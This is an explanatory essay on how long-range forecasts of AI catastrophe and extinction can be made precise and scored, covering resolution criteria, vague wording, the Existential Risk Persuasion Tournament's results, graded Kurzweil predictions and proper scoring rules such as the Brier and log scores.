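# Scoring long-range forecasts of AI risk: vagueness, hedging and accountability

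## What a forecast needs before it can be wrong

Forecasts of AI risk are statements about whether artificial intelligence will cause large-scale harm, what kind of harm, and when. AI researchers, company executives, professional forecasters and members of the public all make them, and the forecasts influence policy and which dangers people work on first. They are hard to check because most of the harms, if they come at all, are years or decades away, and vague wording often makes checking harder. Researchers have methods for grading forecasts against events, but these only work on statements of a particular form.

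The warning that "advanced AI could pose a catastrophic risk in the coming decades" is compatible with every outcome, because it only says "could". Suppose that in 2100 eight billion people are alive and AI has caused some serious accidents. Anyone who gave the warning can point to the accidents, or say that the risk was real and people averted it. A critic can reply that no catastrophe came, and the wording doesn't settle the argument. There is little to argue about if the forecast was instead "there is a 10% probability that AI reduces the human population below 5,000 before 2100". The event did not happen, so a forecaster who said 10% did worse than one who said 1% and better than one who said 60%.

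The 10% forecast has a defined event, a deadline and a probability. An outsider could judge the outcome mostly by counting people, though people might dispute whether AI was the cause. A complete version also names the judge. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, a question posted by the user lbiii (2024) on the public forecasting website Metaculus, has the same threshold. It closes on 1 January 2100, and the site's administrators are scheduled to give a verdict that July. The combined estimate from 76 forecasters was 2%.

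For scoring purposes, a forecast is a probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Its horizon is the time from the forecast to that date, here about 75 years. Its resolution criteria are the written conditions that specify what counts as the event happening, the deadline and who judges. The question "resolves" when the judge applies them. Vagueness is wording that leaves open which outcomes would count for or against a forecast. It differs from uncertainty, since someone who says 50% about a sharply defined event is very uncertain but not vague. Hedging means reporting something other than one's real belief to reduce the risk of looking wrong. A researcher who privately believes 30% but publishes 10%, because 30% would sound alarmist, is hedging even though the published number is precise.

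### Event, deadline and judge

Public statements about AI risk usually lack at least one of these parts. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". This is more specific than most warnings, yet Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post and a few lines later misstated it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. Ten years from September 2026 is 2036, and "the next decade" could also mean the 2030s, which run to the end of 2039. The error matters because, if the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year.

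Other researchers supported Hubinger in looser terms. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" that people will disastrously and permanently lose control of AI "in the very near term". This statement includes no probability or date, and people would disagree about when control had been lost.

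Putting a number on a forecast does not make it specific enough to be wrong. P(doom), short for "probability of doom", usually means a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects some well-known estimates: 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy, above 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, 46% from Paul Christiano and 20% from Yoshua Bengio. It also notes that many of these experts give no timeframe, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. The list therefore may not rank these people by pessimism. The same person could consistently give extinction a 20% chance this century and some permanent loss of human control a 99.9% chance eventually.

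Surveys have the same weakness. The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, included a question with no deadline about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a mean of 14.4% within 100 years from a 2023 survey, probably the same one, which included several wordings of the question. If so, adding a 100-year deadline barely changed the mean. Respondents may expect almost all of the danger to fall within 100 years, or they may not have thought much about dates in either case.

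Finally, someone must be able to judge whether the forecast came true. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the Clairvoyance Test, devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant who read it could look into the future and say definitively whether the event happened. One of the guidelines' examples of a question that does not easily pass is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" A clairvoyant could watch everything the AI ever did and still not know how to answer, because nobody has specified what counts as a goal or how to tell where one came from. The guidelines advise replacing such a big question with several specific ones. Metaculus also tells writers to name a source that will still exist at the deadline, and to say what happens if it stops publishing.

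Careful writing reduces these failures but does not eliminate them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled. They built a system in which AI agents write the questions, and an expert forecaster who checked the outcomes of 100 of them by hand had to throw out three. One relied on data collection that a US government shutdown had stopped, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the necessary figures. These questions had horizons of about three months. Over 75 years, many more agencies, datasets and websites will disappear, as will the people who remember what a question meant.

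### What a score is for

A score grades a forecast once the outcome is known. Someone who has said "70%" a few hundred times can find out whether those events happened about 70% of the time, and adjust. Scoring also changes what people are willing to say if money or reputation depends on it, ideally by rewarding honesty more than caution or drama. Everyone else can use scores to decide whom to trust when two forecasters disagree about something that has not happened yet.

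A probability forecast can't be judged on a single outcome. If an event with a 10% forecast happens, the forecaster may have been wrong or may have been right about an unlikely event. Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many questions to tell a well-founded 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If ten independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, exactly seven will happen about 27% of the time and exactly six about 20% of the time, so the two forecasts are hard to tell apart after ten questions.

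A score also needs a point of comparison, often the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus have resolved "yes". Someone who knew only that could answer 30% every time, and a forecaster who cannot beat that strategy has shown no skill. There is no useful base rate for human extinction, because it has never happened and people disagree about which past events, if any, belong in the same class as the arrival of a very capable AI.

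Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, complains of a different fault, that people make up a number when a question has too many strands to hold in mind. A forecast can have this fault even if its resolution criteria are flawless. Specifying an exact event and date adds no evidence for the probability. It only makes it possible to discover later, over enough questions, that a forecaster's numbers were made up.

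### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The main source of checkable long-range forecasts of AI risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. Short-range here means two years at most, according to a reply beneath the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), and nobody has a proven record of forecasting 78 years ahead, the span from 2022 to 2100.

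*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's later review of the results, counts 172 questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives 59, presumably because it counts a question with several deadlines only once. Participants first submitted forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Over four stages in all, they argued, revised their numbers and wrote out their reasons, typically spending dozens of hours. The organisers paid for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. Accuracy would take too long to establish for questions beyond 2030, so on those they rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

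Two of the AI questions matter most here. For catastrophe, the criterion was that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For extinction, it was that AI wipes out humanity or brings the population below 5,000. Participants gave a probability for each of three deadlines, and Hadshar, in a post written jointly with the institute, reports the medians:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
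|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe is between five and six times as high. Both groups answered the same question with the same deadlines, so different meanings of "doom" cannot explain a gap that large, though they might explain the spread among famous P(doom) figures. The two groups disagreed about what will happen, and they disagreed about other dangers too, though less. The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. The Forecasting Research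 Institute found the two groups furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds during months of discussion, even though they were offered money for persuading others.

The median forecasts for extinction come from 29 experts and 88 superforecasters, and neither group was a random sample. According to a passage from the tournament's report, which a reader quoted under the announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common. This difference in who took part could explain some of the gap between the medians.

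In a separate survey of the public, people who gave their answers as odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, replying to readers, thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, since most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a reader answered that even a much smaller effect could shift the estimates a great deal. The resolution criteria were equally clear in both formats, so clear criteria don't prevent this effect.

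The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a standing panel of experts who estimate the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, which the institute published in September 2026, gives their estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The tournament's experts had earlier said 0.35% and 5%. The panels have different members, so the lower figure for 2050 is weak evidence that anybody became less worried. The same article contrasts the panel with a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. If that description is right, Amodei and the panel disagree by more than the gap between 25% and 2% suggests, because extinction is a much more extreme outcome than the death of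 10% of people.

By the institute's latest count, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes. These cover topics such as AI benchmark scores and the price of hydrogen. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them. The next batch resolves in 2030, and the question about extinction by 2100 has more than seventy years left.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) anticipated this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, three months before the tournament opened. They wrote that questions that resolve quickly and cleanly are of debatable relevance to the long-run danger, while rigorous answers to the questions policymakers most need may take decades, by which time it may be too late to act. They also expected the delay to affect the forecasts, because people who will not learn how they did for 10 or 20 years feel less accountable, and Tetlock's earlier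 research had found that forecasters make stronger, more theory-driven claims when feedback comes late. The statements most people hear, such as a "meaningful risk" in "the very near term", are so vague that nobody will be able to say whether they were right, even in 2100.

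## How vagueness protects a forecaster

A forecaster whose wording is vague can wait for the outcome and then decide what the forecast meant. They can claim to have been right if something like the event happens, or otherwise say they meant something else. Some forecasters are vague without planning to do this, because they are in a hurry or have not yet worked out how to describe what they fear. Nobody can score a vague forecast, whether or not the vagueness is deliberate.

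### The forms of vagueness

Forecasters often use a word where they should give a probability. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) says that "superintelligent AI could lead to existential catastrophe". It also says that advanced AI could radically transform society "in the coming decades", and that this could be very good for humanity, very bad or a strange mix. It is hard to think of a transformation that would not fit that description. These sentences come from the introduction, though, and the paper later calls for forecasting targets that people can evaluate unambiguously. A forecaster who says "likely" commits to more than one who says "could", but can still claim afterwards to have meant 55% or 90%, whichever looks better.

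Even "will" is less definite than it sounds, because some people apparently agree that something will happen while thinking it more likely not to. After the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the organisers surveyed participants about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly everything people can. About 38% of the superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years", meaning by the end of 2072. Only about 26% gave it a probability of 50% or more by 2070, according to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Among experts, the figures were 61% and 36%. The two-year difference between the deadlines can't account for much of either gap.

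Leaving the event undefined protects a forecaster just as well. The forecaster Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI", according to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, and forecasts depend heavily on which one is used. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 50% chance that by 2060 a single AI system would pass four specific tests: a two-hour conversation with judges trying to identify it as an AI, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning an old Atari game quickly. In the later survey, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, or to change the economy as profoundly. They gave a 3.8% chance that AI would push world economic growth above 15% in a year by the same date. Journalists and researchers call all of these things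 AGI, or something close to it.

Some of that spread comes from carelessness. The same superforecasters put the chance of 15% growth by 2100 at 3%, lower than their figure for 2070, which is inconsistent if the two questions describe the same event. But the 2023 survey of AI researchers had a similar result. The researchers put even odds on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and on machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

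"Loss of control" is harder still to define. *Pillars To Convergence* responds to a question about the probability of an existential catastrophe "due to loss of control over an AGI system" if people develop AGI by 2070. The essay argues that people are more likely to hand over control willingly, even eagerly, than to lose it. If that happened and ended badly, one judge would say that humanity had lost control, and another would say that it had given control away and the question should resolve "no". Stating a condition and asking for a number would not settle their disagreement.

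Other statements have no deadline. Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known forecast, which Mindplex's *An extropian festival* calls "famously stark", is "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." It sounds certain, with no "could" or "perhaps". But if a company announces a superintelligent AI and everyone is still alive five years later, a defender can say that this AI was not "it", or that five years is too soon. The superforecasters' 50% for 2060 expresses as much doubt as a probability can, but it is more precise than Yudkowsky's forecast because a judge in 2061 could run the four tests.

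Forecasters can also leave conditions unstated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's projection that 47% of jobs were susceptible to automation in the coming decades. The number is exact, but "susceptible" covers any job that a machine could do if the machine were cheap, the law allowed it and the employer wanted it, so the projection may still be correct even if most of those jobs survive.

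Forecasts of catastrophe have a worse version of this problem, because a frightening estimate may lead people to take precautions, and it can be unclear whether the forecaster meant the risk with or without them. *Hurdles of using forecasting* considers asking for the probability if nobody takes any precautions, but that question can never be resolved once somebody does.

Excuses can protect a forecaster after the event. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer. In 2009 people still typed most of their text. Speech recognition has since become very good, and an admirer could say that Kurzweil was right but early. If that excuse counts, the date no longer matters, and every forecast of a technology that eventually arrives comes true. A forecaster can also claim to have been "almost right" if nobody specified beforehand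 how close the forecast had to be.

### Grading old predictions

Several people have graded the same predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so they are a good test of how much these excuses can protect a forecaster. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 and graded 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", a success rate of 94%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, which reports these figures, calls scoring such prophecies "a difficult and contentious exercise".

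Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, was not satisfied with any of the available ratings of Kurzweil's predictions, so Armstrong first graded ten chosen at random. Five were true to some extent, four were false to some extent, and one was impossible to classify, as Armstrong reports in *Assessing Kurzweil*. Armstrong then sought other graders. According to the detailed account of the method, the full set had 172 statements, and nine of the 18 volunteers graded some of them. Each worked through the list in a different random order, marking statements true, weakly true, weakly false, false or "cannot decide". The graders marked about as many statements right as wrong, which Armstrong thought pretty good for ten-year predictions, and could not decide on just over 10%. Armstrong also concluded that Kurzweil was very poor at self-assessment.

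Alex Knapp graded the 2009 predictions for Forbes and found most of them wrong, The New Atlantis reported. Graders therefore rated the same book 94% right, about half right and mostly wrong, partly because they counted predictions differently. A prediction with three parts, two of which came true, is one near-success on Kurzweil's list and might be two successes and a failure on Armstrong's. A stricter grader would call the whole prediction false, because the parts were supposed to come true together.

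Vague wording can lead two people to score a forecast differently even when they agree about the facts. Ray Kurzweil predicted that wireless connections would replace the cables between computer components. Stuart Armstrong marked this weakly true because wireless technology had clearly spread, although his own office was full of cables. A reader marked it false because wired mice, displays and printers were still common. If Kurzweil had written that more than half of new printers would be wireless, they could have looked up the answer.

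When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, 46 people volunteered to grade 105 statements. They had instructions to judge the world as it was in 2019, not in the possibly unusual year when they were grading. Even so, their agreement was only "medium", according to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). More graders make the average steadier, but they can't give a vague prediction a definite meaning.

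The programmer Dan Luu graded a longer list of futurists, including Kurzweil, but could not score John Naisbitt because his predictions were too vague. *Hurdles of using forecasting* quotes Luu's explanation that inaccurate futurists keep their reputations by picking out a few predictions that came true, or that "vaguely sounded similar to an accurate prediction", and using these to sell their next predictions. Luu adds that they rarely examine their past errors seriously. Vague wording probably encourages this, since a forecaster who can reinterpret every miss has no clear errors to learn from.

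*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes what was probably the widest search for old forecasts that could be graded. Muehlhauser, who worked for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. Muehlhauser found a few studies that had checked large collections of these forecasts and commissioned another, but mainly concluded that it is hard to learn much from any of them.

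Imprecise wording was the first obstacle to scoring. One 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser wonders how many services are "many", and whether a machine that does well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Another forecast from that year was for a central data store "with wide access", some time between 1971 and 1991. If that means something like the internet, the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

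Even a precise forecast could be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two sources the commissioned researchers found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. There were usually no forecasts from a simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare with the forecasters' own, so nobody could tell whether they had done something difficult. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

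Most of the old forecasts also lacked a statement of how confident the forecaster was. A forecaster who gets half their predictions right has done badly if they claimed 90% confidence in each, but well if they claimed 50%. Where forecasters did indicate confidence, they used words such as "possibly" or "likely". Muehlhauser says such words can mean hugely varying degrees of confidence, and lists six studies of how people interpret them, though without vouching for the studies.

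### What a missing number costs

In 1961 a misreading of this kind helped to start an invasion. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were favourable, although the general who wrote the report had expected people to read it as "not too good". Friedman, Baker and colleagues tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, then ask whether anything is still lost by leaving out the number when readers do understand the words, which no empirical work had answered at the time.

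Many people in intelligence and foreign policy argued that world politics is too complicated for anyone to tell a 60% chance from a 70% one. They thought vaguer estimates might even be more accurate, because people tend to be overconfident and rounding would moderate their most extreme judgments.

Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. The 380 yes-or-no questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers calculated each forecast's Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. They then sorted the probabilities into a few ranges, replaced each one with the midpoint of its range, and recalculated the scores. Two ranges correspond roughly to an analyst who writes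 "we judge that" an event will or will not happen. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to the official list of phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain", that US intelligence analysts have used since 2015. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
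| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Rounding never helped on average, even for untrained people working alone. The superforecasters' percentage losses look large partly because their original scores were so good. Someone who says 2% about an event that does not happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the 2% to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two ranges, raises the score to 0.0625. That is more than 150 times as large, but still not a terrible score. With two ranges, the superforecasters' median loss was 142%, far below their average loss of 562%.

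Using the seven official phrases, each with a published range, reduced most people's accuracy by less than 1%, which partly supports using words instead of numbers. But this figure assumes that readers know the ranges and take the midpoint. Friedman and colleagues measured only the loss from coarseness, and Kennedy's kind of misunderstanding would add to that loss.

The official list would work much less well for AI risk. The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 that differed about eightfold. Both medians fall under "remote", the lowest phrase on the list, so the list would not show the disagreement. However, people in Friedman's data made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. The results show that people can make fine distinctions about the next few months, but they don't show whether people can do the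 same for 2100.

### Thresholds and judges

The obvious remedy for a vague event is a numerical threshold. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about future events that would change their minds on extinction from AI. They then had to turn loose remarks into resolvable questions. One interviewee was worried about AI locking "lots of people" out of control of their own destiny in some administrative matter. The finished question counts this as having happened if, for example, by 2030 AI systems cut off at least 1% of a country's population from their money for a year or more, or stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy from taking part in a national election. For comparison, the researchers note that about 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a criminal conviction.

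Words like "reliable" need different treatment. *AI and Its Consequences* includes a question on whether, by the end of 2026, an AI can watch a video of a chess game and "highly reliably" tell whether a player broke the rule that you must move a piece you touch. The system qualifies only after outsiders have had ample opportunity to search for real games it gets wrong. The decision then rests with evaluators or on "broad public consensus", which may be hard to recognise when people are still arguing.

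When question writers can't find a suitable threshold, they can name a person to judge the outcome. Muehlhauser thinks that human judges could in principle make almost any imprecise forecast resolvable, though this would often be too expensive. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants to forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists, so they did not have to agree on a definition. The superforecasters' median probabilities were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 9%, 46% and 87%, but only five of them answered.

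Making Bostrom the judge settles who decides whether AI counts as AGI, but it also means that forecasters are predicting his judgment as well as AI progress. He might raise the bar as AI improves, or decide that "AGI" is a useless term and not apply it to anything. Hadshar points out that, if their numbers are taken at face value, the superforecasters expected AI to pass the four tests described earlier well before Bostrom would call it AGI. Bostrom was also born in 1973, so someone else would have to make any new judgment in 2100. Discussion narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' estimates by 42%, while the spread among the AI experts roughly tripled. With only five experts, one change of mind could have caused that increase, but they may also have made different assumptions about how Bostrom would judge.

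A question in *Conditional Trees* handles some of these problems better. It started from the remark that someone develops "advanced, planning, strategically-aware" AI, a category from the researcher Joe Carlsmith's work. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands reasonably well what it could do with power over people. The question resolves "yes" if by 2030 Carlsmith is at least 90% confident that such an AI exists. If he is unavailable, the decision goes to a panel nominated by people who were researchers at Open Philanthropy in 2022.

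The judge here is Carlsmith, who wrote the definition, and he resolves the question "yes" only if he is at least 90% confident. If he is 85% confident at the deadline, the question resolves "no", even though he thinks the AI very probably exists. A forecaster who expects such an AI by 2029 but thinks Carlsmith is cautious should therefore give a low number, which will mislead anyone who reads it as a forecast about AI. Using a panel makes the result depend less on one person's temperament, but someone has to choose the panel.

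### When precision loses the point

McCaslin and colleagues knew that a resolvable question can fail to capture the worry behind it. For each draft question, their writers considered how it could resolve "yes" without the feared event happening, or "no" even though it had happened. They also checked how much of the interviewee's meaning the question kept, though some was still lost.

One interviewee worried about powerful, fairly general AI systems "wrecking important social equilibria/institutions (like democracies)" while people responded inadequately or did not care. The finished question has two parts, and both must come true by 2030. First, a single AI system must score highly on a large set of exam questions, explore the whole first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after at most 100 hours of play, and earn $100 million. Second, at least one listed sign of social decline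 must appear, such as a net two million people moving from democratic to autocratic rule, or riots and violence against civilians doubling since 2022.

The criteria do not require the AI to have caused the decline, so a capable AI system in California and an unrelated coup in a small country would be enough for a "yes". The inadequate human response is also missing from the question. Yet the criteria do require the AI to have learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, so an AI that wrecked several democracies without meeting that requirement would not count.

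Using an expert panel to resolve a question can also change its meaning. Another interviewee's warning sign for 2030 was that creating an extinction-level virus is physically possible and that small groups can get hold of the technology. In the finished question, a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists considers what is likely to be possible within the next 70 years. The question resolves "yes" if at least 60% of them think such a pathogen possible in that time and at least 30% think it could cost less than $5 million. It could therefore resolve "yes" in 2030 even if nobody could make the virus until the 2090s. The panel's prediction would still be worth knowing, but the interviewee was describing a danger that would already exist by 2030.

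### The case for loose wording

These failures are the best argument for leaving some forecasts vague. People who study a new danger often notice it before they can define it, and defining it too early can fix attention on the wrong thing. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in chess programs' ratings and correctly predicted that a program would surpass Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this a rare success and suggest that other AI forecasts failed because their targets were less specific. But the program could only play chess, so the forecast was little help to anyone who wanted to know when machines would think like people. Similarly, a definition of "loss of control" that required an AI to seize power would miss the willing surrender that *Pillars To Convergence* describes.

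Precision also takes time that may be better spent elsewhere. Muehlhauser writes that most of the forecasts Open Philanthropy staff made about their own grants were imprecise, because stating the most important factors exactly would have been nearly impossible or taken far too much time. A colleague can still learn something from such a forecast about what the writer expects, as long as both understand that nobody may ever be able to judge it right or wrong.

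People who complain of false precision are objecting to the exact probability, not to an exact description of the event. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, doubts that estimates of 60% and 70% differ in anything except how convinced the analyst feels. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that it avoided numbers because they would imply more rigour than it intended. Friedman and colleagues found that the extra detail made forecasts more accurate, which is a good answer for questions that resolve within months. Nobody has that evidence for forecasts about 2100, and a figure such as 74.8%, the median of about 30 people's guesses, certainly looks more exact than it is. Even so, it gives readers a probability they can round to "about three quarters", which they can't recover from a forecast that says only that something "could" happen.

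The case for vague wording is much stronger for events than for probabilities. Even for events, it applies while people are still working out what worries them, and it doesn't entitle them to claim a success later. *Hurdles of using forecasting* recommends a middle course, following work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Question writers ask about several overlapping definitions of a fuzzy idea and combine the answers into an index. This costs more and can be dull for the forecasters, and some ideas, such as "disempowering humanity", remain ambiguous. But someone who has given a separate number for each of five definitions of AGI can't later claim to have meant only the one that came true.

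## How proper scoring rules make hedging costly

Once a forecast has a number and clear resolution criteria, anyone can score it, but not every formula discourages hedging. The simplest formula gives forecasters the probability they assigned to whatever happened, so saying 80% earns 0.8 points if the event happens and 0.2 if it does not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a fair die to show that this formula rewards people for claiming more certainty than they have. Someone who knows that the chance of a six is one in six, and says so, averages about 0.72 points per roll, but would average 0.80 by saying 5% and 0.83 by saying 0%.

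### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. It is proper if reporting one's real belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The expected score is calculated from the forecaster's own probabilities, so a proper rule encourages honesty even in people whose beliefs are wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition as an inequality. Let S(q, p) be the expected penalty for someone who believes p and reports q. The rule is proper if S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p) for every p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when q = p.

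A rule that gave every forecast the same score would be proper, because forecasters could not gain by lying, but it would give them no reason to tell the truth. Some scores in use have a milder version of this fault. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, analyse a family of weather scores that are proper but not strictly proper, so a badly wrong forecast can have the same expected score as the forecaster's real belief.

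The idea also began in weather forecasting. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier was the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the general condition for such a rule in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

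### The Brier and log scores

The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. If the event happens, the penalty is (1 − q)², and if it does not, the penalty is q². Weighting these by the forecaster's own probabilities gives the expected score:

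p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), depends only on what the forecaster believes, so they cannot change it by reporting something else. The second, (p − q)², is the expected loss from misreporting. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

A forecaster who thinks an event has a 20% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If they say 50% instead, to avoid looking foolish either way, they will score 0.25 whatever happens. Hedging makes their score certain, but worse by 0.09 on average.

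Because the loss is squared, a small hedge adds very little to the expected penalty. A forecaster who believes 20% but says 25% adds 0.0025, one thirty-sixth of what saying 50% would add. A proper rule guarantees that honesty gives the best expected score, but forecasters often care about other things too. A researcher who believes 30% but publishes 10% adds 0.04 to their expected penalty, and may think that worthwhile if the honest number would lose them a job or a grant.

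The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so higher is better and a perfect forecast scores 0. Someone who believes p and reports q can expect

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

To find the best report, differentiate with respect to q. The slope is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero when q = p and negative when q is above it. The log score is therefore strictly proper too. The expected loss from misreporting is

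p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

in units called nats. Reporting 50% while believing 20% costs about 0.19 nats. In the die example, the honest forecaster averages −0.45, against −0.54 for someone who says 5% and −0.50 for someone who says 30%. Similar rules exist for forecasts that give a range instead of a single probability.

### Why vagueness has to go first

Both derivations assume that the forecaster reports one number before the outcome is known. Suppose instead that someone who believes 40% says only that the event is "a real possibility". If it happens, they say they meant about 60%, and if it doesn't, they say they meant about 20%. Their Brier score is then 0.16 or 0.04, so their expected score is 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.088, compared with 0.24 for a forecaster who honestly reports 40%. The vague forecaster knows no more, but their average score will look like that of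 a well-calibrated person who is about 90% sure of every answer.

Taggart and Loveday, of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, point out that weather researchers use "hedging" in two senses. Traditionally it means issuing a forecast that differs from one's real judgment before the outcome is known. Some researchers instead use it to mean relabelling forecasts afterwards to improve their average score, for example by changing some "dry" forecasts to "light rain" once the results are in. Proper scoring rules discourage the first practice but not the second, which can be prevented by writing down each forecast as a number that nobody can change.

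A score can also resist relabelling but still encourage strange forecasts. Taggart and Loveday tested SEEPS, a widely used score for rainfall forecasts that sorts each day into dry, light or heavy precipitation. Relabelling improves a SEEPS average only if the original label was right less often than the base rate, so SEEPS is fairly resistant to it. They then imagined a weather system that brought the same rainfall probabilities, with a median of 2.5 mm, to nine places with different climates. To get the best expected SEEPS score, a forecaster would have had to forecast more than about 6 mm in the driest places and less than 0.2 mm in the wettest.

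### What propriety does not do

A proper score gives people no reason to pretend to be surer than they are. Someone who honestly says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and can't expect to do better without learning more. Better-informed people will have better scores on average. A forecaster who has no idea whether AI will cause a catastrophe should still say so.

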